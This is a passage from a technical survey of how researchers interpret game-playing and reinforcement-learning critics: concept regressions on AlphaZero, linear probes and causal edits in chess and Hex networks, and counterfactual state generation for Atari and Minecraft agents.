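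The smaller weights are less certain. In the 2021 version, material starts to matter at 16,000 steps and space emerges late with a fairly low weight, while in the 2022 version space is among the first two concepts to appear. The two accounts may be compatible, because a weight can be statistically different from zero and still be negligible, but they give quite different impressions of when AlphaZero learned about space.

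The size of the weights also depends on how confident the network's predictions are. If the network doubled every input to its final tanh, all six weights would double without any change in the concepts' relative importance. Dividing by the pawn's weight removes this effect from the piece values, but the six concept weights are not normalized this way. Some of their increase after 32,000 steps could therefore come from the network's predictions becoming more confident.

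The paper's main text also gives no score for how closely either formula reproduces v. This omission matters a great deal if a good fit amounts to understanding, because the plotted weights would look much the same whether the six concepts accounted for 95% of the variation in AlphaZero's estimates or 50%.

### Piece values that depend on the position

A formula based on piece counts gives a bishop the same weight whether it is attacking the enemy king or stuck behind its own pawns. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, tried to predict how much a piece's value depends on its surroundings. They define the value of piece x in position P as the change in the engine's evaluation E when the piece disappears:

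$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

This is one of the many comparisons that a Shapley value averages. Like Spinnato's scores, the evaluations include a search, here by Stockfish 17 to a depth of 20. The main dataset has about 12.3 million piece values from 533,540 positions in grandmaster games played in 2023.

The team trained several networks to predict these values. The simplest received only the piece's type, colour and square, so it could learn little more than the average value for each combination. Others also received a 512-number summary of the whole board, produced by a network trained to compress and reconstruct positions. Adding the summary reduced the average error from 77.99 to 65.45 centipawns, or 16%. On a second dataset, of Magnus Carlsen's games, the error fell from 83.19 to 72.67.

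In two of the team's examples, Black has a bishop on g7. A chain of White pawns blocks the bishop in one example, and in the other the bishop is central to Black's attack. The network with the board summary predicted a value of −453 centipawns for the blocked bishop and −950 for the attacking one (negative because they help Black), while a network without the summary predicted −539 for both. Material can't explain the difference, since both pieces are bishops. However, these are the network's predictions, and Stockfish's own evaluations with and without each bishop would be more direct evidence.

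Averaging over positions gives another set of general piece values:

| Method | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-written sum | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Regression on AlphaZero's game results | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Removal from grandmaster positions (*PAWN*) | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

Rooks and queens have surprisingly low values in the last row. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is because recent versions of Stockfish tie their evaluations to the chances of winning. A player who has lost a knight is usually losing already, so losing a queen instead doesn't make the expected result proportionately worse. The tanh in McGrath and colleagues' formula has a similar effect. With the invented weights above, an extra queen has 9.5 times the weight of an extra pawn, but raises the output from zero by only about five times as much.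 The differences between rows may therefore come from their different scales rather than from different estimates of how useful a queen is.

*PAWN* shows that static piece values miss part of what a piece is worth, but its best predictor is itself a neural network rather than a short formula, with an opaque summary of the board as input. The predictor's average error is more than 40% of the median value of a pawn in the same data, probably in part because the summary leaves out whose turn it is. Because many games share the same openings, 6–8% of the test positions also appeared in training, so the reported accuracy may be slightly too high.

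### How mobility can get credit for material

Even a formula that fits well may give the wrong reasons. Here is an invented critic that responds only to material: its estimate is 0.1 for each pawn's worth of material lead. In ordinary games, the player with more pieces usually has more moves available too, as in these four positions:

| Material lead | Mobility lead (extra moves) | Critic's estimate | 0.035 × mobility lead |
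|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| −1 | −4 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| −3 | −8 | −0.30 | −0.28 |

The critic's estimates depend on material and not on mobility. Because mobility is correlated with material, a least-squares regression on mobility alone still accounts for 98% of the variation in the estimates, with a weight of 0.035 per extra move. If four extra moves became available with no change in material, the regression would predict a rise of 0.14, but the critic's estimate wouldn't change.

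The general rule is simple. Suppose the estimate is aX + cZ, with both concepts measured from their averages, and a regression includes X but omits Z. Least squares then gives X the weight

$$\hat w_X = a + c\,d$$

where d is the slope of the line that best predicts Z from X. In the example, mobility's true weight a is 0, material's weight c is 0.1, and each extra move goes with 0.35 pawns of extra material. The fitted weight is therefore 0 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035. McGrath and colleagues' formula includes a tanh and minimises absolute errors, so this equation doesn't apply to it exactly, but an omitted concept can shift the weights in the same way.

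Adding material to the regression solves the problem here, giving the correct weights of 0.1 for material and 0 for mobility. But this works only because the label for material matches what the critic computes. If the label recorded only which player was ahead (+1 or −1), the best formula would be −0.1 × (who is ahead) + 0.05 × (mobility lead). This formula reproduces all four estimates exactly, although it gives material a negative weight and mobility a positive one. Four such symmetrical positions are easy to fit perfectly, and a larger sample would expose some error, but credit would still shift from a badly measured concept to a concept correlated with it.

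Both problems could affect the AlphaZero regression. Stockfish 8's evaluation has twelve component terms, and the second regression used six of them. It left out the terms for pawn structure, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). If AlphaZero's estimate responds to a dangerous passed pawn, that response has to show up in the weights of other terms or in the error.

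The six terms also overlap by definition. A queen adds to material, attacks many squares and so adds to mobility, and often threatens enemy pieces or the squares around the king. Imbalance and much of material are both calculated from piece counts, so the near-zero weight on imbalance may mean only that it added little to material. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that concept-based methods like theirs find correlations rather than causes, and that a fixed list of concepts can bias an account of the network toward those concepts.

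Comparisons of the weights across training are more reliable than the weights themselves. The positions and concept values come from the same method for every copy of the network, so the overlap between concepts should stay about the same. A large change in the mobility weight relative to the others therefore suggests that the network changed, but it may have learned something that tends to accompany mobility, such as how to judge an attack, instead of mobility itself.

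The direct test would be to change mobility alone and run the network again. Moving a bishop from behind its own pawns to an open diagonal would keep material the same, but it might also change king safety and threats. Some concepts can't be separated even in principle. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack, where moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. For such pairs of concepts, there may be no answer to what the estimate would be if only one changed.

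### What the formula leaves over

A formula that accounts for nearly all the variation in an engine's evaluations can still miss what makes the engine strong. Most of the variation across ordinary games comes from large differences, such as one player being a rook ahead. But when an engine chooses a move, it compares the positions its possible moves lead to, which often have identical material. A formula based on material gives those positions the same score, so the choice between them depends entirely on the residual, the difference between the engine's evaluation and the formula's.

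Stockfish's history suggests that the residual matters. Its developers thought their hand-written evaluation was probably the best of its class, yet it became unimportant once they had a neural network. The network might win by using concepts unknown to people, or by weighing familiar concepts more precisely in each position. In either case, a fixed weighted sum of the old terms would leave out the improvement.

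AlphaZero's network may also need to look ahead in a way that the old terms never did. When pieces are being exchanged, Stockfish searches deeper until the exchange is over, so its evaluation function doesn't have to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, and McGrath and colleagues argue that its network therefore has to encode some minimal look-ahead. None of the six terms measures this look-ahead directly, though the threats term comes close.

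*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues more broadly that people who study an engine's games through concepts they already have will be biased toward the knowledge they share with the engine. A regression on human concepts necessarily has this limitation, because anything missing from its list of concepts can appear only as error or as misplaced weight on the concepts listed.

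### Prediction without a mechanism

A fitted formula may still be a good summary of a network's evaluations even when it is a poor account of how the network produces them. Textbook piece values don't describe how anyone's brain evaluates a position, but they are worth learning because five numbers let a beginner judge most exchanges. Similarly, a fitted formula compresses a huge network into a few weights, and anyone can test it on new positions. It can also show how two copies of a network differ, as it did for AlphaZero's training.

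This seems right as long as new positions resemble the old ones. The mobility formula above predicts the invented critic well while mobility correlates with material. It fails in a gambit, where a player gives up a pawn for more active pieces. With a material lead of −1 and a mobility lead of 4, the formula gives 0.14 and the critic gives −0.10. Testing on more positions from ordinary games would rarely reveal this failure, because few of those positions come from gambits.

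In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write motifs, short programs that return true or false for a position. One motif, "the player to move is ahead in material", was true in 61.5% of positions where Stockfish gave that player a clear advantage and 5.5% of positions where it gave them a clear disadvantage. The motif is therefore a useful summary, but it misses more than a third of the favourable positions.

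The test of whether a motif explains why one move is better than another uses three groups of eight new positions. The first group follows the better move and keeps its advantage, and the second follows the weaker move. The third follows the better move and a later mistake that loses the advantage, so its positions look similar to those in the first. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones, but it was also true after a later mistake, so it did not explain the advantage.

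They then used regression to predict Stockfish's evaluation from sets of ten motifs, fitting one weight per motif to 200,000 positions. Sets that scored higher on the three-group test produced formulas that agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (correlation 0.66). This supports the defence, since concepts that pass a demanding test also make better predictors.

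The scores were low. Motifs from the best language model averaged 29.6%, compared with 3.1% when the same model simply proposed explanations for each position. Flipping a coin for every position would average about 35%. That comparison is a little unfair, because a motif tends to give the same answer for all the positions in a group, and one bad group is enough to ruin its score. Press and Golubev say that their test measures how well ideas separate good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine uses those ideas.

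## Linear probes: what a value network represents and what it uses

A regression on human concepts compares a network's evaluations with quantities computed outside the network, such as king safety. A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover those quantities from a hidden layer. If the formula recovers king safety much better from the hidden layer than from the board itself, the network has apparently done part of the calculation.

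Reading a concept from a network with a probe does not establish that the network uses it to evaluate positions, but there is a reasonable argument that it does. AlphaZero never saw a human game or a label for king safety, and its training rewarded only good predictions of moves and results. If a concept becomes easier to read as the network gets stronger, it probably helps with those predictions.

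### How a probe works

A probe predicts a concept c from a layer's activations z with a weighted sum:

$$\hat c(z) = w^{\mathsf T} z + b$$

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 in all. A formula with that many weights can easily fit noise. McGrath and colleagues therefore chose the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty on their absolute size, which pushes most of them to zero:

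$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(\hat c(z_n) - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\Big)$$

The network stays fixed. The probe's score is its r² on new positions, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy to the same scale, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. Repeating this for every block and for copies of the network saved during training shows where and when each concept becomes readable.

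No layer can contain more information about a position than the input does, because the network computes every layer from the input. A probe therefore measures how easily a simple formula can extract a concept, not whether the information is there. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand. As controls, they used probes on the raw input to show what the network's computation adds, and probes for random numbers to check that arbitrary labels don't also seem easy to extract from a layer.

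Even with these controls, a score can be hard to interpret. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from all of it:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{r^2_{\text{probe}} - r^2_{\text{floor}}}{r^2_{\text{ceiling}} - r^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Suppose piece counts alone predict mobility with an r² of 0.5. The maximum is 1, because the board completely determines mobility. A probe with an r² of 0.6 then explains only 20% of the variance that piece counts leave unexplained.

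The reference points can also change with the data. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on a different mix of studies. The probe's r² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still recovered about 80% of the ceiling, so the lower r² is not evidence of a worse representation.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed for the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation and for 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They trained most probes on 100,000 distinct positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000.

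Probes began to predict many concepts more accurately at around 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. Their accuracy in predicting Stockfish's total score started to improve a little earlier, after 16,000 steps, and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onward, a probe after the tenth block predicted the score with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results.

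Different concepts were also easiest to read at different depths of the network. Whether the opponent threatened checkmate became steadily easier to read in later blocks, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead. Threats in general and imbalance were easiest to read in an early block and then became much harder to read. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a similar decline in another chess network, which matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers and less well in deeper ones. Accuracy also dropped significantly in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, so some of the probes' success may have depended on familiar openings.

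The concepts that linear probes of AlphaZero predicted poorly mostly involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. A few scored close to zero throughout. The probe itself may be the cause, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and the penalty on weights makes it harder to combine information from many squares.

*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) shows that a linear probe can miss information that a layer contains. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As training went on, a linear probe on the compressed layer got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the reconstruction showed this more and more reliably. The layer must have contained the information, because the network reconstructed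 the position from those 32 numbers alone.

A probe's errors can also help show what a layer represents. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe of AlphaZero's network was furthest off in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Because the two engines search differently, only AlphaZero's network has to allow for pending captures. The probe was apparently picking up AlphaZero's own assessment, which is evidence that the layer contains more than a copy of Stockfish's formula.

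### Shuffled boards and forced wins in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 by 9 board. They used nine concepts, all patterns that players learn, such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

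For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards. Boards without the concept had the same pieces in different places, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces. As a control, the team rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way and trained a second set of probes on the network's activations for these shuffled boards. The shuffled boards hold the same information, but the rearrangement separates neighbouring cells, so the patterns mean nothing to a Hex player. A concept's selectivity is the accuracy of the original probe minus that of the control probe.

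Probes detected ladder patterns, which occur along the edges of the board, with high accuracy. But this control showed that their selectivity was low, so the accuracy was little evidence of what the network had learned about Hex.

Lovering and colleagues call a bridge short-term if it already connects to both edges, so that completing it wins the game, and long-term if it is isolated in the middle of the board. Probes detect short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers. The team offers two untested explanations: short-term concepts may require information from the whole board, which takes more layers to gather, or they may feed directly into the choice of move.

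The team also built 100 test boards for each concept to find out whether the agent could use it. In the tests of patterns that help a player connect, the agent won only if it answered the opponent's moves as the pattern requires. By the end of training, it could use all of these patterns. It did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. Probes for dead cells were also less selective than most.

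Readability and use therefore coincided, but Lovering and colleagues state that they ran no counterfactual study, so they didn't show that the agent fails to play a bridge on boards where the network fails to recognise it. The agent's play also improved before the probes' accuracy did. Their explanation is that the search discovered the concepts first and the network learned them later by imitating the search.

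The tests are also limited as evidence about value estimates because they measured moves. In an AlphaZero-style network, the move and value outputs share the layers being probed. Garcin and colleagues argue that the information an ideal critic needs is generally irrelevant to the actor. A concept in a shared layer might therefore serve only one of the two outputs, and probing can't show which.

### Stockfish's network, which only evaluates

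Stockfish's network avoids this difficulty because it has no move output. An earlier paper by Pálsson and Björnsson, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), compared probes on the network's input with probes after its first hidden layer. The probes recovered every concept more accurately after that layer. The score for "winnable", a term that lowers the evaluation in endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, while the score for space barely changed. This matches the two concepts' importance in a regression on the network's evaluations, where winnable ranked second, after material, and space mattered very little.

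The old hand-written term for king safety agreed poorly with the network, although the network plainly evaluates attacks well. Pálsson and Björnsson found that the term often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, and they conclude that the network has learned a better way to evaluate king safety. A low probe score may therefore mean only that the network evaluates king safety differently from the label.

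In 2024 they tested more directly whether readable concepts matter. They retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out every position that contained a certain concept, and had each version play 9,000 games against a normally trained one. The loss of strength, in points on the Elo rating scale, served as a measure of the concept's importance:

| Positions left out of training | Loss in Elo points |
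|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

Linear probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much. Across all six concepts, the correlation between probe accuracy and lost Elo was 0.69, which Pálsson and Björnsson call moderate, but with so few concepts it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

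For the less important concepts, probes worked about as well on networks trained without examples of the concept as on networks trained with them, even though the former had no opportunity to learn what the concept was worth. The fall in a linear probe's accuracy after retraining was a better guide to importance, with a correlation of 0.83.

Retraining produces a different network, so it shows how useful a concept is for learning chess rather than how the original network uses it. Pálsson and Björnsson also warn that leaving positions out of the training data may remove other valuable concepts that tend to occur in them.

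### A readable concept that does nothing

An invented critic shows how a concept can be readable without affecting the estimate. A hidden layer has two activations, m for the material lead and k for king safety, and the output is

$$V = 0.5\,m$$

A probe for king safety only has to copy k, so its r² is exactly 1. But setting k to zero in every position leaves every estimate unchanged, because the output doesn't depend on k. Better controls or more test positions wouldn't reveal that the output doesn't use k, since the probe already correctly shows what the layer contains.

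Real networks may carry information that their value estimates don't use because it serves another output, as in AlphaZero, or is left over from the input. The information may also be correlated with something the network does use. As McGrath and colleagues point out, testing a probe on new positions doesn't reveal this if the two are also correlated in those positions.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control networks, describes a spectrum of meanings for "represents", from a weak one, where a researcher can extract a correlated signal, to a strong one, where editing that signal steers the network. Most of the chess and Hex results are at the weak end.

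### Testing whether the value output uses a concept

The direct test is to edit the activations and see what happens to the estimate:

1. Take the probe's weights w and scale them to length 1, which gives a direction u.
2. For each position, either remove the part of the activations that lies along u or shift the activations by a fixed amount α along u.
3. Run the rest of the network and record the change in the value output.
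4. Repeat with random directions, making edits of the same size.

The CoinRun researchers made a similar edit to their network's weights, but they measured collisions rather than value estimates.

For a small shift, the change in the estimate is approximately

$$\Delta V \approx \alpha\,\lVert\nabla V\rVert\cos\theta$$

where ∇V is the gradient of the estimate with respect to the layer's activations and θ is the angle between u and that gradient. A probe's accuracy doesn't determine this angle. In the invented critic, the gradient is (0.5, 0) and the king-safety direction is (0, 1), so the angle is 90 degrees and the change is zero.

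The formula also shows that random directions are an easy control to beat. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√d. For one of AlphaZero's blocks this is 1/128, or about 0.008. A concept direction with a cosine of 0.05 would have more than six times the effect of a typical random one, but only 5% of the effect of the most influential direction. In the language models studied in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), deleting a concept's direction removed on average 66.3% of the separation between examples with and without the concept, while deleting random directions removed about 1/d. A more demanding control would use the directions of other concepts that are equally easy to read.

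Removal can also damage information that the researcher meant to keep. Suppose that mobility equals m + k in the invented critic, so a probe reads it perfectly along the direction (1, 1). In a position with m = 2 and k = 0, the estimate is 1. Removing the mobility direction changes the activations from (2, 0) to (1, −1), and the estimate falls to 0.5. It falls because the edit also removed half of the material, the only feature the critic uses, but a researcher could mistake the drop for proof that the critic uses mobility. Pálsson and Björnsson describe earlier research which found in practice that probes partly rely on features other than the concept, so deleting what they read can destroy useful information and still leave some of the concept behind.

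*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a requirement that removing a concept be both complete and selective. Completeness matters when a network has redundant detectors, as the CoinRun network seems to have for buzzsaws. McGrath and colleagues warn that an edit may produce unnatural activations and make the later computation incoherent.

Shifting an activation and removing it can lead to different conclusions about whether a network uses it. Suppose the invented critic had a third activation j that tracked some concept perfectly but only varied between −0.01 and 0.01, and that V = 0.5m + 0.5j. Raising j to 2 would increase the estimate by about 1, but deleting it would never change an estimate by more than 0.005. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) reports a language model that responded to shifts along a direction separating good outcomes from bad ones, but hardly depended on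 that direction otherwise. A natural-sized shift along it changed 3.8% of the model's actions, compared with at most 1% for each of eight control directions. Removing it only reduced the difference that good and bad news made to the model's actions from 0.313 to 0.303.

### Recent tests measure moves and actions

That study measured a policy, as did the other recent ones. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) shifts a reinforcement learning agent's activations along a probe-like direction and checks whether the chosen action changes, using an equally large shift in a random direction as a control. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) starts from value estimates that probes can read inside language-model agents, but it measures the share of decisions that change after an edit. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how much removing a probe's direction changes a critic's value output.

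The closest evidence comes from Leela, an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero's design. Sandmann and colleagues shifted its activations along directions tied to concepts such as king safety and threats, with 50 random directions as a control. Weakening the concept of opponent threats raised the share of puzzles the network solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a substantially larger gain than random directions produced. With the best setting, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but lost 129 it had previously solved. This is good evidence that the concept affects the choice of move. However, the directions came from the gradient of the network's policy output rather than from probes, and the team didn't report how the shifts affected the value output.

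Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed Leela's activations into sparse features and found one that marks positions with very high value estimates. In 89.9% of the cases where it was active, the network's estimate was above 0.8. A similar feature marks very bad positions. But when the team edited features, they measured the effect on a move's probability rather than on the value estimate, so it is unknown whether these two features influence the estimate or only correlate with it.

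Probes can decode information from Leela that the network has not been shown to use. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network encodes the opponent's future moves even in cases where swapping in activations from an altered position gives no conclusive evidence that it uses those moves.

The missing test on Leela would take little extra work. Its move and value outputs share the same main network, so the edits that Sandmann and colleagues made also reach the value output, and someone would only have to record it. Probe studies have focused mainly on policies rather than value functions, and Naderi and colleagues note that the same is true of research on counterfactual states.

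## Generating a state that the critic would value differently

Suppose a critic's estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and an operator wants to know why. One way to answer is to generate a state that is as similar as possible to the current one but that the critic would value at 0.9. If the only difference is that the generated state has no enemy, the enemy accounts for the drop. On this view, the best explanation of an estimate is the smallest realistic change to the state that would alter it.

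Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that a counterfactual state picks out a few changes instead of scoring every feature. It also shows whether those changes raise or lower the value estimate, whereas a squared saliency score does not distinguish a threat from an opportunity. Because the critic evaluates both states, any difference between its two estimates must come from the differences between the states.

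### The search and its target

If s is the current state and v* is the target estimate, the problem is

$$\min_{s'}\; d(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s') = v^{*} \ \text{ and } s' \text{ is plausible}$$

where d measures how much two states differ. In practice, a search usually replaces the strict condition on the estimate with a penalty. Adapting a loss that Gajcin and Dusparic describe for classifiers gives

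$$L(s') = \lambda\,\big(V(s') - v^{*}\big)^2 + d(s, s')$$

A large λ forces the estimate close to the target, while with a small λ the search can return a smaller change that misses it. This loss does not keep s′ plausible, so plausibility requires another term or a restricted set of states.

When the output is an action, the search for a counterfactual state can stop once the agent's action changes, for example from left to right. A value estimate has no such boundary, and accepting any change would be useless because slightly brightening one pixel will usually change the estimate a little. Someone therefore has to choose how much the estimate must change, and that choice can determine the explanation.

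The choice of target can change which feature explains the estimate, even for the same state and critic. The invented critic from the first section estimates value as 0.5 + 0.3 × (keys held) − 0.1 × (steps to the exit), which gives 0.7 for two keys and four steps. Suppose d, the size of a change, counts 1 for each step and 2 for each key. If the target is 0.6 or lower, the smallest change is to move one step further away (d = 1), so the explanation is the distance to the exit. If the target is 0.4 or lower, the smallest change is to lose a key (d = 2), because moving away would take three steps (d = 3), so the explanation is the number of keys.

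The target value is easiest to defend when it comes from the question being asked. To explain a sudden drop, the target could be the estimate from just before it. To explain why a state is unusually promising, it could be the average estimate over visited states, which Beechey and colleagues use as their baseline. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) look for the smallest change to a series of actions, such as an hour of insulin doses, that would have raised the return by any amount. Their algorithm avoids trivial improvements by weighing the gain against the size of the change, using a weight that someone still has to choose.

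### Counterfactual frames for Atari agents

The best-known method of this kind explains an agent's actions rather than its value estimates. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) built a network that redraws an Atari frame so that the agent would choose a different action. The agents had a critic, but the method uses only the policy, and they leave the value network to future work.

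The method first trains an encoder to compress each frame into 16 numbers, and a generator to rebuild the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Left alone, the generator would ignore the probabilities. A third network therefore tries to predict them from the 16 numbers, and the encoder learns to make this impossible. Whatever affects the choice of action must then come from the probabilities. To explain a frame, the method works as follows:

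1. Run the agent on the frame and record the 256 activations of its last hidden layer.
2. Convert these into a more compact code w₀, using a network trained so that small movements in the code still correspond to realistic activations.
3. Starting from w₀, use gradient descent to find a code w that makes the desired action a′ more likely while staying close to w₀:

$$\min_{w}\; \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(w, a')\big)$$

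4. Turn the new code into action probabilities and pass them, with the frame's original 16 numbers, to the generator.

Adapting step 3 to values looks easy, because the critic's output depends on the same 256 activations. One could replace the second term with λ(V(w) − v*)². Adapting the generator would take more work, since it would have to learn to draw frames from a value estimate instead of action probabilities.

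Olson and colleagues ran two user studies using Space Invaders with people who were not experts in machine learning. In one, 30 participants rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and counterfactual frames was not statistically significant, but it was almost a full point, so the result is little evidence that people can't tell them apart.

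The other study asked 60 participants which of two agents was flawed. The flawed agent had trained with its own ship hidden, yet it scored about as well as the normal one. Half the participants saw generated frames, and the other half saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently.

| | Found the flawed agent from video alone | Found it after explanations | Also named the flaw after explanations |
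|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The real frames were realistic but often differed from the original in many ways at once, which confused people. This supports the emphasis on small changes. The generated frames helped because the flawed agent's ship always stayed in the same position in them. However, the researchers doubled a training setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its frames easier to see, so the two agents' frames were produced slightly differently.

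Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested whether the generated frames would change the agents' actions by feeding the frames back to them. Frames from the earlier method produced the desired action in only 17–28% of cases, not much better than picking one of the five or six actions at random. A new method, which translates frames from one action's category to another's, as image software turns horses into zebras, reached 46–70%. The agents normally receive four successive frames, but the test used four copies of one frame, so the lack of motion may have lowered both results. Even so, an explanation can evidently help people find a flaw without being right about individual states. Huber and colleagues suggest that the earlier frames helped because they did not change the objects that the agent ignored.

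The later literature is small and still mostly about actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that use counterfactual states. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict backwards in time to show what the world would have had to look like for the agent to prefer another action.

### Searching for states with high or low values

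Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do search by value. They train a generator on 10,000 frames of an agent's play, so that 100 numbers are enough to draw a frame, and then adjust those numbers until the agent's action values meet some objective. For states that look bad whatever the agent does, they minimise

$$T^{-}(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

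where the qᵢ are the action values. This is a smooth version of the highest action value. With action values of 5, 3 and 1 and β = 1, it gives about 4.7, and it approaches 5 as β grows. For an agent that always takes its best action, the highest action value is the value of the state, so minimising T⁻ finds states with low value estimates. Other objectives raise the lowest action value, or widen the gap between the best and worst actions.

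The method revealed weaknesses. In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that must surface for air. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames where a particular action had a high value, many of the results showed an almost empty oxygen meter, whichever action they had picked. Surfacing is the only sensible action then, so they suspected the agent hadn't learned this. They watched it play and confirmed that it died mainly from suffocation.

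They also trained a simulated car among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. The low-value states they generated contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They predicted that the agent had not learned how bad such a collision would be, and when they moved it to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over. This successful prediction is much better evidence than a plausible picture alone. But if the generator's training frames contained few or no near-collisions, it may have been unable to produce them, however low the agent would have valued them. Checking the agent's value estimates on real frames of an imminent collision would have distinguished between these explanations.

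The search starts from random numbers instead of a particular frame, and nothing keeps the result close to one, so these states are not strictly counterfactual explanations. They show what sort of state the agent gives a high or low value, but not why it valued a given state at 0.6. The method would become the search defined above if it started from the code of a real frame and penalized moving away from it.

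### Swapping patches between Minecraft images

Melnik, Harter and colleagues (2021), in *Critic Guided Segmentation of Rewarding Objects in First-Person Views*, come closer to this, because they alter particular images and measure the critic's response. They used recordings of people playing Minecraft, who earned a reward of 1 for each log they collected from a tree. They trained a critic to predict the discounted reward from a single image, then paired images whose estimates were above 0.7 with images whose estimates were below 0.3.

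For a high-value image A and a low-value image B, a second network outputs a mask M, which marks part of A. Swapping the marked pixels between the images gives two new ones: X is A with the marked region filled in from B, and Y is B with that region pasted in from A. The mask network learns to minimise

$$(V_A - V_Y)^2 + (V_B - V_X)^2 + |M|$$

with suitable weights on the terms. Suppose the estimates for A and B are 0.8 and 0.2. With an empty mask nothing moves, so the first two terms are 0.36 each. A mask that captured everything responsible for the difference would give Y an estimate of 0.8 and X an estimate of 0.2, which makes both terms zero. Swapping the whole image would do the same, so the last term penalises large masks.

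The target for each altered image is the critic's estimate for a real one, so it isn't arbitrary. The same patch must also lower the estimate of one image and raise that of another. A drop alone would be weak evidence, because almost any damage to an image might lower its estimate.

The team compared the masks with the true outlines of tree trunks in 18,000 test images. Their measure was the overlap between mask and trunk divided by the total area that the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match:

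| Method | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Mask covering the whole image | 0.12 |
| Saliency map of the critic | 0.22 |
| Swapping, without the test of raising image B | 0.35 |
| Swapping, with the critic's image-processing layers frozen | 0.38 |
| Full method | 0.41 |
| Full method with clean-up of the masks | 0.45 |

The advantage over saliency is large, but the score measures how well the masks find tree trunks rather than how well they explain the critic. If the critic had relied on leaves, a correct mask would have covered the leaves and scored badly. In the full method, the critic also keeps changing while the mask network learns, so the version with a frozen critic explains a given critic better, even though it scored slightly lower.

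### Criteria for a good counterfactual state

Gajcin and Dusparic collect seven criteria from research on classifiers and discuss how each changes for an agent that acts over time:

| Criterion | Requirement | Complication for agents |
|---|---|---|
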